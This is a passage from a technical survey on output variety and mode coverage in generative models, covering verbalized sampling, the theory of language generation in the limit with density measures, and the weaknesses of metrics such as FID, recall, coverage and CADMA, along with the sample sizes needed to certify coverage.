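Fine-tuned models still hold much of the information that is missing from their single answers. In verbalized sampling, a method from Zhang and colleagues, the user prompts the model for five answers in one reply, each with a probability. The prompt can also limit answers to the tails, for example to those with a probability below 0.10. In creative writing, the method raised a measure of variety to between 1.6 and 2.1 times its value under an ordinary prompt and recovered 66.8% of the base model's variety.

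They also asked a model to name US states. With an ordinary prompt, it mostly named a few states, such as California and Texas. The probabilities that Claude 4 Sonnet wrote out, averaged over ten trials, had a KL divergence of only 0.12 from the states' frequencies in a large pre-training collection.

Jang and colleagues found a similar gap. Total variation from the target distribution was 0.03 when they asked for a list of draws or a table of probabilities, and at least 0.43 for every method that asked for one draw per call. But the prompt stated the target, so the model could succeed largely by copying it. Their more informative test used 100 public opinion survey questions. When they gave GPT-4o a series of invented personas and pooled the answers, the total variation from the real survey results was 0.46. Asking once for the distribution of answers reduced it to 0.22.

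Karouzos and colleagues conclude that methods applied when the model is used cannot solve the problem alone, while Zhang and colleagues conclude that such methods can mitigate it. Their experiments are compatible. Karouzos and colleagues suppressed the model's written reasoning, which recovered no variety, but they did not ask for several answers at once, as verbalized sampling does. Changing the prompt changes the distribution the model samples from, so an answer that has almost vanished under one prompt can be common under another. After verbalized sampling, about a third of the base model's variety was still missing.

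Other researchers change the training. *Sample What You Say* (2026) describes earlier work that fine-tunes models either on exact token probabilities computed from a target distribution or on samples from it. The fine-tuned models sampled more accurately, including from families of distributions not seen in training. The paper's own method is closest to reinforcement learning methods in which the reward for one answer depends on the other answers in its group. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes DivPO, which selects rare but good answers as training examples, and Spectrum Tuning, which trains on many valid answers to the same request.

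### Generating from an unknown language

A separate line of theory concerns which strings a generator can produce without also producing invalid ones. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan posed this problem in 2024 as a game called **generation in the limit**, where a language is any infinite set of strings, such as all grammatical sentences or all true statements.

1. Both players know a list of candidate languages L₁, L₂, and so on, which may be infinite. An adversary secretly picks one of them, K.
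2. At each step the adversary reveals a string of K, in any order, so that every string of K appears eventually.
3. The generator replies with a string that the adversary has not revealed.
4. The generator succeeds if, from some step on, all its replies belong to K.

The generator sees only positive examples, and nobody tells it when a reply is wrong.

For example, let L_n contain every string made only of a's (a, aa, aaa and so on) and the strings of up to n b's, and let L_∞ contain every string of a's and every string of b's. Suppose the list begins with L_∞. The obvious strategy of generating from the first language on the list that fits the examples fails if K is L₁, because every example also fits L_∞, so the generator may forever produce bbb, which is not in K.

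Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that for every countable collection of languages, meaning one that can be written as a list, some generator succeeds. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) explain the method in *On the Limits of Language Generation*. A language on the list is critical if it fits the examples so far and is a subset of every earlier language that also fits. The generator uses the last critical language it can find.

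- After finitely many steps, the examples have ruled out every language listed before K that does not contain K. From then on K is critical.
- Any critical language listed after K is a subset of K, so everything generated from it is valid.

In the example, if the longest string of b's revealed so far has m letters, the last critical language is L_m. The generator never makes an error, but when K is L_∞, it never produces a string of b's longer than those it has seen.

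### Validity against full breadth

Kleinberg and Mullainathan asked whether some other method could be both valid and broad. Kalavasis and colleagues treat the generator at each step as a distribution over strings. The generator is valid if every string it can produce is in K, and it has full breadth if it can produce every string of K that is not among the examples.

Their negative theorem concerns collections that are not identifiable, a notion from work by Gold in 1967 and Angluin in 1980. A collection is identifiable if some method, given positive examples, eventually names K correctly and then never changes its answer. Angluin showed that this requires every language L in the collection to have a tell-tale set, which is a finite set of strings from L that no proper subset of L in the collection fully contains. L_∞ has no such set, because any finite set of its strings is also contained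 in some L_n. Most collections of interest are not identifiable.

Kalavasis and colleagues prove that, for every collection that is not identifiable, no generator in a large class can reliably achieve both validity and full breadth. In their main setting, the examples are independent random draws from K. For each generator in this class, there are a language and a distribution for which the chance of failure does not shrink to zero, however many examples it is given. Validity alone is easier, since the chance of an invalid output can fall exponentially with the number of examples.

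The small collection shows why, in the version with an adversary.

1. The adversary starts to list L₁. A valid generator must cope with K = L₁, so at some step its support lies inside L₁.
2. The adversary then reveals bb and continues as if K were L₂, until the support lies inside L₂.
3. It continues through L₃, L₄ and so on, and every string of a's or b's eventually appears. The whole sequence is therefore a proper listing of L_∞.
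4. At infinitely many steps, however, the support was inside some L_n and missed all longer strings of b's. The generator never settles on full breadth for L_∞.

This argument does not depend on how the generator works, but to extend the result to every collection that is not identifiable, Kalavasis and colleagues assume that a program can decide whether a given string is in the generator's support. If a generator had validity and full breadth, its support together with the examples would eventually equal K. We could then check strings against that support to reject every wrong language listed before K, and so identify K, which is impossible for a collection that is not identifiable.

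The assumption holds for every generator that produces text one token at a time, including all current language models. A softmax model sampled directly has every string in its support, so it has full breadth but is also invalid. Truncation such as top-p sampling can remove invalid strings from the support, but it may also remove valid ones. Later papers proved the impossibility without the assumption for collections that violate a weaker form of Angluin's condition. The impossibility also remains when the generator may omit finitely many strings of K, if its support must eventually stop changing.

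Negative examples remove the obstacle. Gold showed that if the adversary labels every string as inside or outside K, the generator can pick the first language on the list that agrees with all the labels so far. Each wrong language before K eventually contradicts some label, so the choice settles on K, and the generator can then produce all of it. In the small collection, labeling bbb as outside K leaves only L₁ and L₂. Kalavasis and colleagues suggest that human feedback in post-training can supply negative examples. Their result shows that such feedback carries enough information in principle, but in the experiments on real models described above, post-training usually reduced variety.

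### Covering half of a ranked language

Full breadth at a single moment is a strict demand, and a generator that misses a string now may produce it later. *Density Measures for Language Generation* (2025) therefore counts every string that the generator ever outputs. List the strings of K in a fixed order, for instance by importance. The **lower asymptotic density** of the output set O is

lim inf, as n grows, of (number of the first n strings of K that are in O) / n

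The lower limit (lim inf) is the largest value that the fraction eventually stays above, apart from arbitrarily small dips. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's method can have density 0. The 2025 paper gave a method whose density is always at least 1/8, and *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* (Kleinberg and Wei, 2025) raised that guarantee to 1/2 for every countable collection.

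No method can guarantee more than ½, even if it knows K, because the adversary can always reveal the highest-ranked string that neither player has used. At each step until the first n strings run out, the adversary takes one of them and the generator takes at most one, so the adversary ends up with at least half. The missing half then consists of strings that the generator received as examples. If the generator outputs C strings per example, the limit becomes C/(C + 1).

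Kleinberg and Wei also consider an adversary who never reveals part of K. If the revealed part has lower density α, the generator can still reach a density of at least α/2. This density counts valid strings anywhere in K, and the result does not guarantee any output from the withheld part.

Allowing errors does not necessarily increase breadth. In *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026) let the generator make errors forever, at a limited rate, and study collections too large to write as a list. For any density up to ½ and any positive error rate, they construct a collection for which a generator can achieve exactly that density and error rate. No generator for that collection can achieve a lower error rate, and none can achieve a higher density, however many errors it makes.

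### Gaps in one region

A generator's output can have high lower asymptotic density and still leave large gaps far down the ranking. Suppose K is the positive integers and the generator produces all of them except the blocks from 2^k to 2^k + k, for k = 0, 1, 2 and so on. It misses only about 0.02% of the first million integers, and its output has density 1. Yet it misses 20 consecutive integers starting at 524,288, and the gaps grow without limit.

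**Lower Banach density** detects such gaps. It is the lowest covered fraction in any window of consecutive strings, in the limit as the windows get longer. For this generator it is 0. The measure makes sense when a string's position is meaningful. For example, if nearby strings concern similar topics, a long gap is a missing topic.

Valid generators cannot guarantee local coverage for every collection of languages. *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (Kleinberg and Wei, 2026) constructs a countable collection for which the adversary can force every valid generator to a lower Banach density of 0. A later paper, *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (Kleinberg and Wei, 2026), determines the highest possible lower Banach density for every language in every countable collection.

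The argument uses chains of shrinking languages, K = M₀ ⊃ M₁ ⊃ … ⊃ M_r. The adversary first reveals only strings of the smallest language, M_r. Because M_r could be the true language, a valid generator must eventually stay inside it. The adversary then reveals a string from the next larger language, which opens a new layer of strings to the generator, but the adversary has already taken the first one. From a layer with m strings in some window, the generator can secure at most m/2, rounded down. Its score on the window is

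(1 / length of window) · Σ over layers of ⌊m_i/2⌋

If a window of ten strings has two strings from each of five layers, the score is 0.5. With layers of 3, 3 and 4 strings, it is 0.4. With one string from each of ten layers, it is 0, because the adversary takes every string as it opens the layer.

A chain of fixed length loses at most half a string per layer, which is negligible in a long window. To force zero coverage, a collection must therefore contain longer chains as the window grows. The adversary must also be able to keep the generator at each level, so a step down the chain counts only if no finite set of examples (a tell-tale set) rules out all the smaller languages. In the collection of a's and b's, only L_∞ lacks a tell-tale set, so no chain has more than one such step and a generator can reach a local coverage of ½.

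The Cantor–Bendixson rank measures this depth. It is the number of rounds needed to empty the collection when each round removes every language that has a tell-tale set relative to the languages that remain. The small collection takes two rounds. Kleinberg and Wei prove that when the rank is finite, a generator can always reach ½ in every long window. Without that restriction, the best value for a language can be any number from 0 to ½, and a single generator attains the best value for every language in the collection.

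Text representations usually have many dimensions, where coverage guarantees are weaker. If strings are points in a grid of two or more dimensions and the windows are boxes, the adversary can force zero coverage of some languages even when the generator knows K. This happens because some boxes are huge but contain very few strings. Excluding such boxes restores coverage of almost ½ for languages of finite rank.

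A single generator may also be unable to guarantee the best possible density on every language at once. Kleinberg and Wei describe a collection with one special language K₀. Some valid generator guarantees a density of ¼ on K₀, and another guarantees ½ on every other language. But if a single generator guarantees x on K₀ and y on the others, then x + y ≤ ½, so a guarantee of ¼ on K₀ limits the guarantee on the others to ¼.

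### The parallel with pointwise coverage

Asymptotic density averages over the whole ranking, so good coverage elsewhere can hide a distant gap, just as a global distance such as total variation can be small even when a rare mode is missing. Banach density, like ψ, is local, so good coverage in one place cannot make up for a gap in another. In both theories, the averaged measure permits a broad guarantee, but the local one can be forced to zero unless we restrict the possible targets. The hidden-mode argument and the argument with chains both work because the same examples fit many possible targets, whether distributions or languages.

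The two local conditions still differ, because Banach density depends only on whether a string ever appears, while ψ also depends on how often. A generator that produces some region's strings at a billionth of their proper rate could eventually have full density there. Gaps of bounded length also don't affect Banach density, but a single missing string makes ψ zero.

The limits on coverage also have different causes. Pointwise coverage doesn't restrict invalid output, so a generator can try to cover everything by spreading probability over all possible outputs. That fails when the set of possibilities is infinite or very large, because probabilities must add up to one. In the language game, a generator has unlimited time and no probabilities to divide, so it could eventually produce every string, but this strategy fails because some of those strings would be invalid.

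## How coverage is measured, and what a test can certify

Pointwise coverage is a condition on the ratio g(x)/p(x), but p is unknown, and many generators provide no way to compute g. Developers therefore compare finite sets of generated and real samples. Some of the scores they use barely change when a mode disappears, and the number of samples limits how much coverage they can establish with any score.

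### Good scores with a mode missing

The calculation of FID has three steps.

1. Run the real and the generated images through Inception-V3, a network trained to classify ImageNet photographs. For each image, keep the 2,048 numbers (features) that the network computes just before classifying it.
2. Compute the mean and covariance of the features, μ_r and Σ_r for the real images and μ_g and Σ_g for the generated ones.
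3. Combine them, with Tr for the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries:

   FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½)

The Fréchet Inception Distance is a Wasserstein distance between two Gaussians fitted to the features (*The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, 2022). *Heavy-Tailed Class-Conditional Priors for Long-Tailed Generative Modeling* (2025) states that a score of 0 indicates identical distributions, but this is true only if the features are Gaussian.

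Suppose there is a single feature, and a rare mode with 0.17% of the data lies ten standard deviations from the rest:

P = 0.9983·N(0, 1) + 0.0017·N(10, 1)

The data's mean is 0.017 and its variance is 1.17. A generator that produces one bell curve with this mean and variance has a Fréchet distance of 0, but it puts fewer than two samples in 100 million beyond 6, where the rare mode lies. A generator that copies the main mode perfectly and drops the rare one has a distance of 0.007, the same as if every sample were shifted by 0.08 standard deviations.

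*What FID Hides* (2026) shows the weakness on real features. The researchers started with 512 images of noise and adjusted them to match the Inception mean and covariance of ImageNet. The results still looked like noise, but their FID was 24.7, better than the 58.6 scored by real photographs outside the reference set. Swapping the two sets also leaves FID unchanged, so it cannot distinguish a generator that strays outside the data from one that covers too little of it.

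The thesis *Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data* (2025) found the same problem with actual mode collapse. In all four cases it presents, FID computed within a class was better for a generator that had collapsed on that class than for a more varied one. Using features from CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions, reversed the ranking.

Average likelihood is no more sensitive. As calculated earlier, producing a 1% mode a thousand times too rarely lowers the average log-likelihood by only 0.059 nats. If log-likelihood varies between images with a standard deviation of 500 nats, the average over 10,000 test images has a standard error of 5 nats, about 85 times that drop.

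### Counting modes with a classifier

When the modes are known classes, we can count them with a classifier, as the Stacked MNIST benchmark does. *A Classification-Based Study of Covariate Shift in GAN Distributions* (2017) used the same method to compare class shares. The researchers trained five GANs without labels on class-balanced data. All five produced clearly unbalanced classes, and further training did not fix this.

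The classifier's own mistakes matter most for rare modes, a caution that *The Neural Coding Framework for Learning Generative Models* (2020) also attaches to its class counts. If the classifier recognizes a share t of the true examples of a mode and wrongly assigns a share f of all other images to it, the measured share is

t·q + f·(1 − q)

where q is the share that the generator really produces. For a mode with 0.1% of the data, a false-positive rate f of 0.1% is enough to make a generator that never produces the mode appear to cover it fully. This is why Zhong and colleagues had to look at the supposed "1"s themselves.

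When the data has no named classes, a common alternative is to cluster the real data into bins and compare the shares of real and generated data in each bin. *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2018) describes a test that divides the difference between the shares by its standard error and counts the bins where the result is significant. Passing this test is weak evidence of coverage. With 1,000 real and 1,000 generated images, a bin with one real image and no generated ones has a z-score of 1, below the usual threshold of 1.96.

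### The birthday test

*Do GANs actually learn the distribution?* (Arora and Zhang, 2017) estimates how many different images a GAN can produce from the chance of finding duplicates among its samples. If a generator produces N distinct images equally often, the chance of a duplicate among s samples is about 1 − e^(−s²/(2N)), which reaches one half at s ≈ 1.18·√N. With N = 365, this is why two people in a group of 23 probably share a birthday.

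1. Draw s images.
2. Use an automatic measure of similarity to find the 20 closest pairs.
3. Look at these pairs and decide whether any are duplicates.
4. Repeat with new batches.

If duplicates turn up in at least half of the batches, the number of distinct images is at most of order s².

They tried the test on GANs trained on CelebA, a set of more than 200,000 celebrity photographs. For DCGAN, batches of about 400 were enough to produce duplicates, which suggests at most about 160,000 distinct faces. A model that returned the training photographs would need batches of about 530. The duplicates did not closely resemble any training photograph, so the GAN lacked variety without having memorized its data. ALI, a GAN that also trains an encoder, needed batches of 1,000, which suggests up to a million faces.

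On CIFAR-10, which has 6,000 images per class, one GAN's batches had to reach 500 images before they were likely to contain near-duplicate ships, but only 50 for cars and frogs. Variety grew almost in proportion to the discriminator's size before leveling off, consistent with the theory that a discriminator of limited size cannot detect that a generator has small support. A 2018 version of the work added a theorem showing that ALI's objective has the same weakness. *Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (2018) summarizes the work.

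Inferring a small support from duplicates assumes that the generator produces its images roughly equally often. A generator that returned one particular image 0.42% of the time and never repeated anything else would also produce duplicates in half of all batches of 400. Arora and Zhang acknowledge this and argue that such unevenness is itself a failure. The test is also unreliable on blurry images, such as those from their VAE, because people cannot tell whether two images show the same face. And it measures variety without comparing the output to the data, so a generator with millions of different faces could pass without ever producing a face with glasses.

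### Recall and coverage from neighbors

Precision and recall do compare the output with the data. To estimate the curve that Sajjadi and colleagues defined, we pool the real and generated features, cluster them, and find the shares p_c and g_c of each cluster c. Each positive number λ then gives one point on the curve:

precision = Σ min(λ·p_c, g_c), recall = precision/λ

In the three-outcome example from the start, precision and recall are both 0.98 at λ = 1. At λ = 0.01, recall is 1 and precision is 0.01, which is the coverage constant. With real data, the same calculation gives the constant only for whole clusters.

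Most published scores use nearest neighbors instead.

- **Improved recall** draws a ball around each generated image that reaches its k-th nearest generated neighbor. The score is the share of real images inside at least one ball.
- **Coverage** draws a ball around each real image that reaches its k-th nearest real neighbor. The score is the share of balls that contain at least one generated image.

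Naeem, Oh and colleagues introduced coverage in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* (2020) because recall is sensitive to outliers and does not reach its maximum even when the real and generated distributions are identical. In computing recall, a single generated image far from the others gets a huge ball, which can contain many real images.

The choice of metric can change how two models compare. On ImageNet, *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* reports a recall of 0.76 for both a latent diffusion model and the RQ-Transformer, but a coverage of 0.93 for the diffusion model and 0.59 for the RQ-Transformer.

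Nishankar, Sanjeewani and Perera (2026), in *M3-Score*, compared recall and coverage on brain scans from a diffusion model. When they discarded 80% of the generated scans, recall rose from 0.086 to 0.308, because the remaining scans were farther apart and the balls around them grew. Coverage fell from 0.384 to 0.152. They removed the scans at random, so the generator's distribution did not change, although they describe this as a test of mode dropping. Both scores therefore depend on the number of samples as well as on the generator.

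How coverage responds to a shortage follows from a short calculation. Suppose the two sets are equally large and the generator produces images near x at r times their true frequency. Going outward from x, each neighbor is real with probability 1/(1 + r). The ball is empty of generated images only if the first k neighbors are all real, so x counts as covered with probability

1 − (1 + r)^(−k)

With k = 5, the probability that a real image x counts as covered is 0.97 when the model generates images near x as often as they occur in the data (r = 1), 0.87 when it generates them half as often (r = ½), and 0.38 when it generates them a tenth as often (r = 0.1). Halving their frequency therefore lowers the score by only about 0.1. Dropping a mode with 0.1% of the data lowers coverage by about 0.0009, which is less than the random variation of about 0.0017 with 10,000 real images.

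*All Current Generative Fidelity and Diversity Metrics are Flawed* (Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar, 2025) tests six diversity metrics on artificial data with known answers. All six failed when one wide cluster replaced two separate modes. All were also sensitive to dataset size, many of them even at around 10,000 points. The paper concludes that these metrics can help rank models but cannot establish that a model is good.

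### Clipped Coverage and CADMA

*Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* (Salvy, Talbot and Thirion, 2025) introduces Clipped Coverage, a score whose absolute value is meant to be meaningful. It counts the generated images in each real image's ball, divides by k, caps the result at 1 and averages over the real images. The cap stops a crowded region from making up for an empty one.

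A perfect generator averages only 0.75 at k = 5, because its counts vary by chance. Salvy and colleagues therefore calculate the expected average when a share x of the output is useless and the rest is perfect, and convert that average to 1 − x. As they replaced more CIFAR-10 images with noise, Clipped Coverage was the only coverage metric that fell in a straight line. Its companion, Clipped Density, measures fidelity by counting how many real images' balls contain each generated image, with the same kind of cap.

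*CADMA* measures coverage by matching real images to generated ones. It draws a ball around each real image, with k = 70 and a limit on the radius, and pairs each real image with at most one generated image in its ball, using each generated image at most once. Capacity-aware coverage is the largest possible number of pairs divided by the number of real images. If ten real images share a single generated neighbor, ordinary coverage counts all ten as covered, but capacity-aware coverage counts only one.

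Two further scores describe the mismatch:

- The drop score is ordinary coverage (with CADMA's balls) minus capacity-aware coverage. It measures real images that have generated neighbors, but too few of them.
- The collapse score is the share of generated images that lie in some ball but have no partner.

The controlled experiments moved generated samples from six of seven Gaussian modes into the seventh, or from nine CIFAR-10 classes into the tenth. Other versions replaced samples with outliers. The correct score is the overlap between the two distributions, Σ min(p, g), which falls from 1 to 1/7 for the Gaussians and would reach 1/10 for CIFAR-10. The table gives the average distance from the line of correct scores.

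| Metric | Gaussians, samples moved | Gaussians, outliers | CIFAR-10, samples moved | CIFAR-10, outliers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improved recall | 0.206 | 0.214 | 0.252 | 0.179 | 0.213 |
| Coverage | 0.204 | 0.203 | 0.239 | 0.189 | 0.209 |
| Clipped Coverage | 0.025 | 0.020 | 0.051 | 0.045 | 0.035 |
| CADMA | 0.019 | 0.023 | 0.039 | 0.025 | 0.027 |

The two new metrics are a large improvement, but the overlap they track is 1 minus the total variation distance, so dropping the 0.17% mode would move either score from about 1.000 to 0.998. The experiments removed large parts of common modes, so they do not test whether the metrics can detect the loss of a rare one.

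A CADMA drop score near zero also doesn't rule out a missing mode. The score returns toward zero once a mode has vanished completely, because images with no generated neighbor lower ordinary and capacity-aware coverage equally.

Strong classifier-free guidance raised the capacity-aware coverage of DiT-XL/2 on ImageNet from 0.786 to 0.826, but the collapse score also rose, from 0.042 to 0.145, so the model produced more usable images and more near-repeats. Because this evaluation requested 25 images of each class, it could not detect any tendency to neglect a class. For StyleGAN-XL on CIFAR-10, the matching showed too many red cars and no old-style aircraft or roosters. Lists like these may be more useful to a developer than the score.

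### How many samples a test needs

Suppose a mode receives a share q of the generator's output. All m samples miss it with probability (1 − q)^m, which falls to 5% at about

m = 3/q

If a mode has a true share of 0.001 and a coverage constant of 0.1, the model generates it with probability q = 0.0001, so we need about 30,000 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If it does not appear in 30,000 samples, we can conclude with 95% confidence that its coverage is below 0.1.

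Seeing the mode once does not prove that its coverage is at least 0.1, because a mode with a coverage of only 0.002 would still appear in about 6% of such tests. Certifying a coverage of at least 0.1 requires seeing the mode seven or more times in 30,000 samples, which would be unlikely at any lower coverage. The number of samples required depends on how far the generator's coverage is above the threshold. The table gives the sample sizes at which a test with 95% confidence also has a 95% chance of passing the generator.

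| True coverage of the mode | Samples needed to certify at least 0.1 | Appearances needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,300 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 18,300 | 5 |
| 0.2 | 157,000 | 23 |

Published evaluations often use 50,000 generated images, as *Generative Modeling via Drifting* did for its recall scores. A mode that never appears among them may still make up as much as 0.006% of the model's output.

Testing many regions at once takes more. If K equally common regions divide the data, the number of samples needed to see every one of them, with 95% probability, when each has a coverage of 0.1 is at most

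m = 10·K·ln(20K)

For 1,000 regions this is 99,000, and for a million it is 168 million. Twenty yes-or-no attributes, such as glasses or a hat, already define about a million combinations.

No number of samples can certify coverage at a single point. If a test draws m samples from a generator with continuous output, then any point x that the data can produce has a ball around it that receives only 1/(100m) of the generator's output. Removing that output and rescaling the rest gives a new generator with ψ = 0. But in 99% of tests the original generator would produce no sample in the ball, so the test cannot reliably distinguish the two. Computing g(x) helps only at the points we check, and p(x) is still unknown there.

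A test can give evidence that a model covers most of P. If we check 10,000 new real images and find a generated image close to each one, we can be 95% confident that at most 0.03% of the data would fail the same check. A rare mode could lie within that 0.03%, and the test cannot check modes absent from the real sample, for the reasons given in the section on finite data.

### Choosing regions and features in advance

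These confidence levels assume that we chose the regions before looking at the results. If we divide the data into 1,000 equally common regions and draw 10,000 samples from a perfect generator, each region should receive ten samples on average, but about three regions will receive two or fewer by chance. If we then pick out the region with the lowest count and report only that, the generator will appear to undersample it.

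Bi and colleagues point out that clustering data and then testing the clusters on the same data produces too many false discoveries. One remedy is to find suspicious regions with half of the samples and test them with the other half, though they note that a rare group may be missing from one half.

The choice of features also determines which failures a test can find. Every region in feature space corresponds to a set of images, so the coverage constant measured on features can never be lower than the one for the images. A shortage found in the features is therefore real, but good coverage there does not rule out a shortage among images with similar features. In Nishankar and colleagues' experiment, a simple score based on Inception features reached only 0.555 at distinguishing real brain scans from generated ones, where 0.5 is chance. The same score with features from a network trained on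 medical scans reached 0.819.

### What to report

A useful report names the groups that matter, fixes them before the test and gives each one's share of the data, its share of the output and an interval for the ratio. This is an invented example with 50,000 generated images:

| Group | Share of data | Generated images | Share of output | Ratio, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 10,400 | 20.8% | 1.04 (1.02–1.06) |
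| B | 1% | 310 | 0.62% | 0.62 (0.55–0.69) |
| C | 0.1% | 4 | 0.008% | 0.08 (0.02–0.20) |
| D | 0.1% | 0 | 0% | 0 (0–0.07) |

Group D does not reach a coverage of 0.1, and only more samples can show whether group C does. Each interval holds only for its own group. For all four to hold together, each should have a confidence of about 98.8%. The intervals also leave out uncertainty in the data shares, which is large for rare groups. A share estimated from 100 real images of a group is uncertain by about 20%. The report should state the classifier's false-positive rate for each group as well.

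The ratio does not show whether the images within a group are varied or realistic, so each group also needs a score for those qualities, computed on the same number of images for every group. *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections* (2026) compared FID at 50 and 600 images per group for the same generator and found that the smaller samples gave scores a median of 29% worse. KID, a related distance without this bias, did not change. A table of FID by group would therefore have made the rarest groups look worst even if the generator had performed equally well on all of them.
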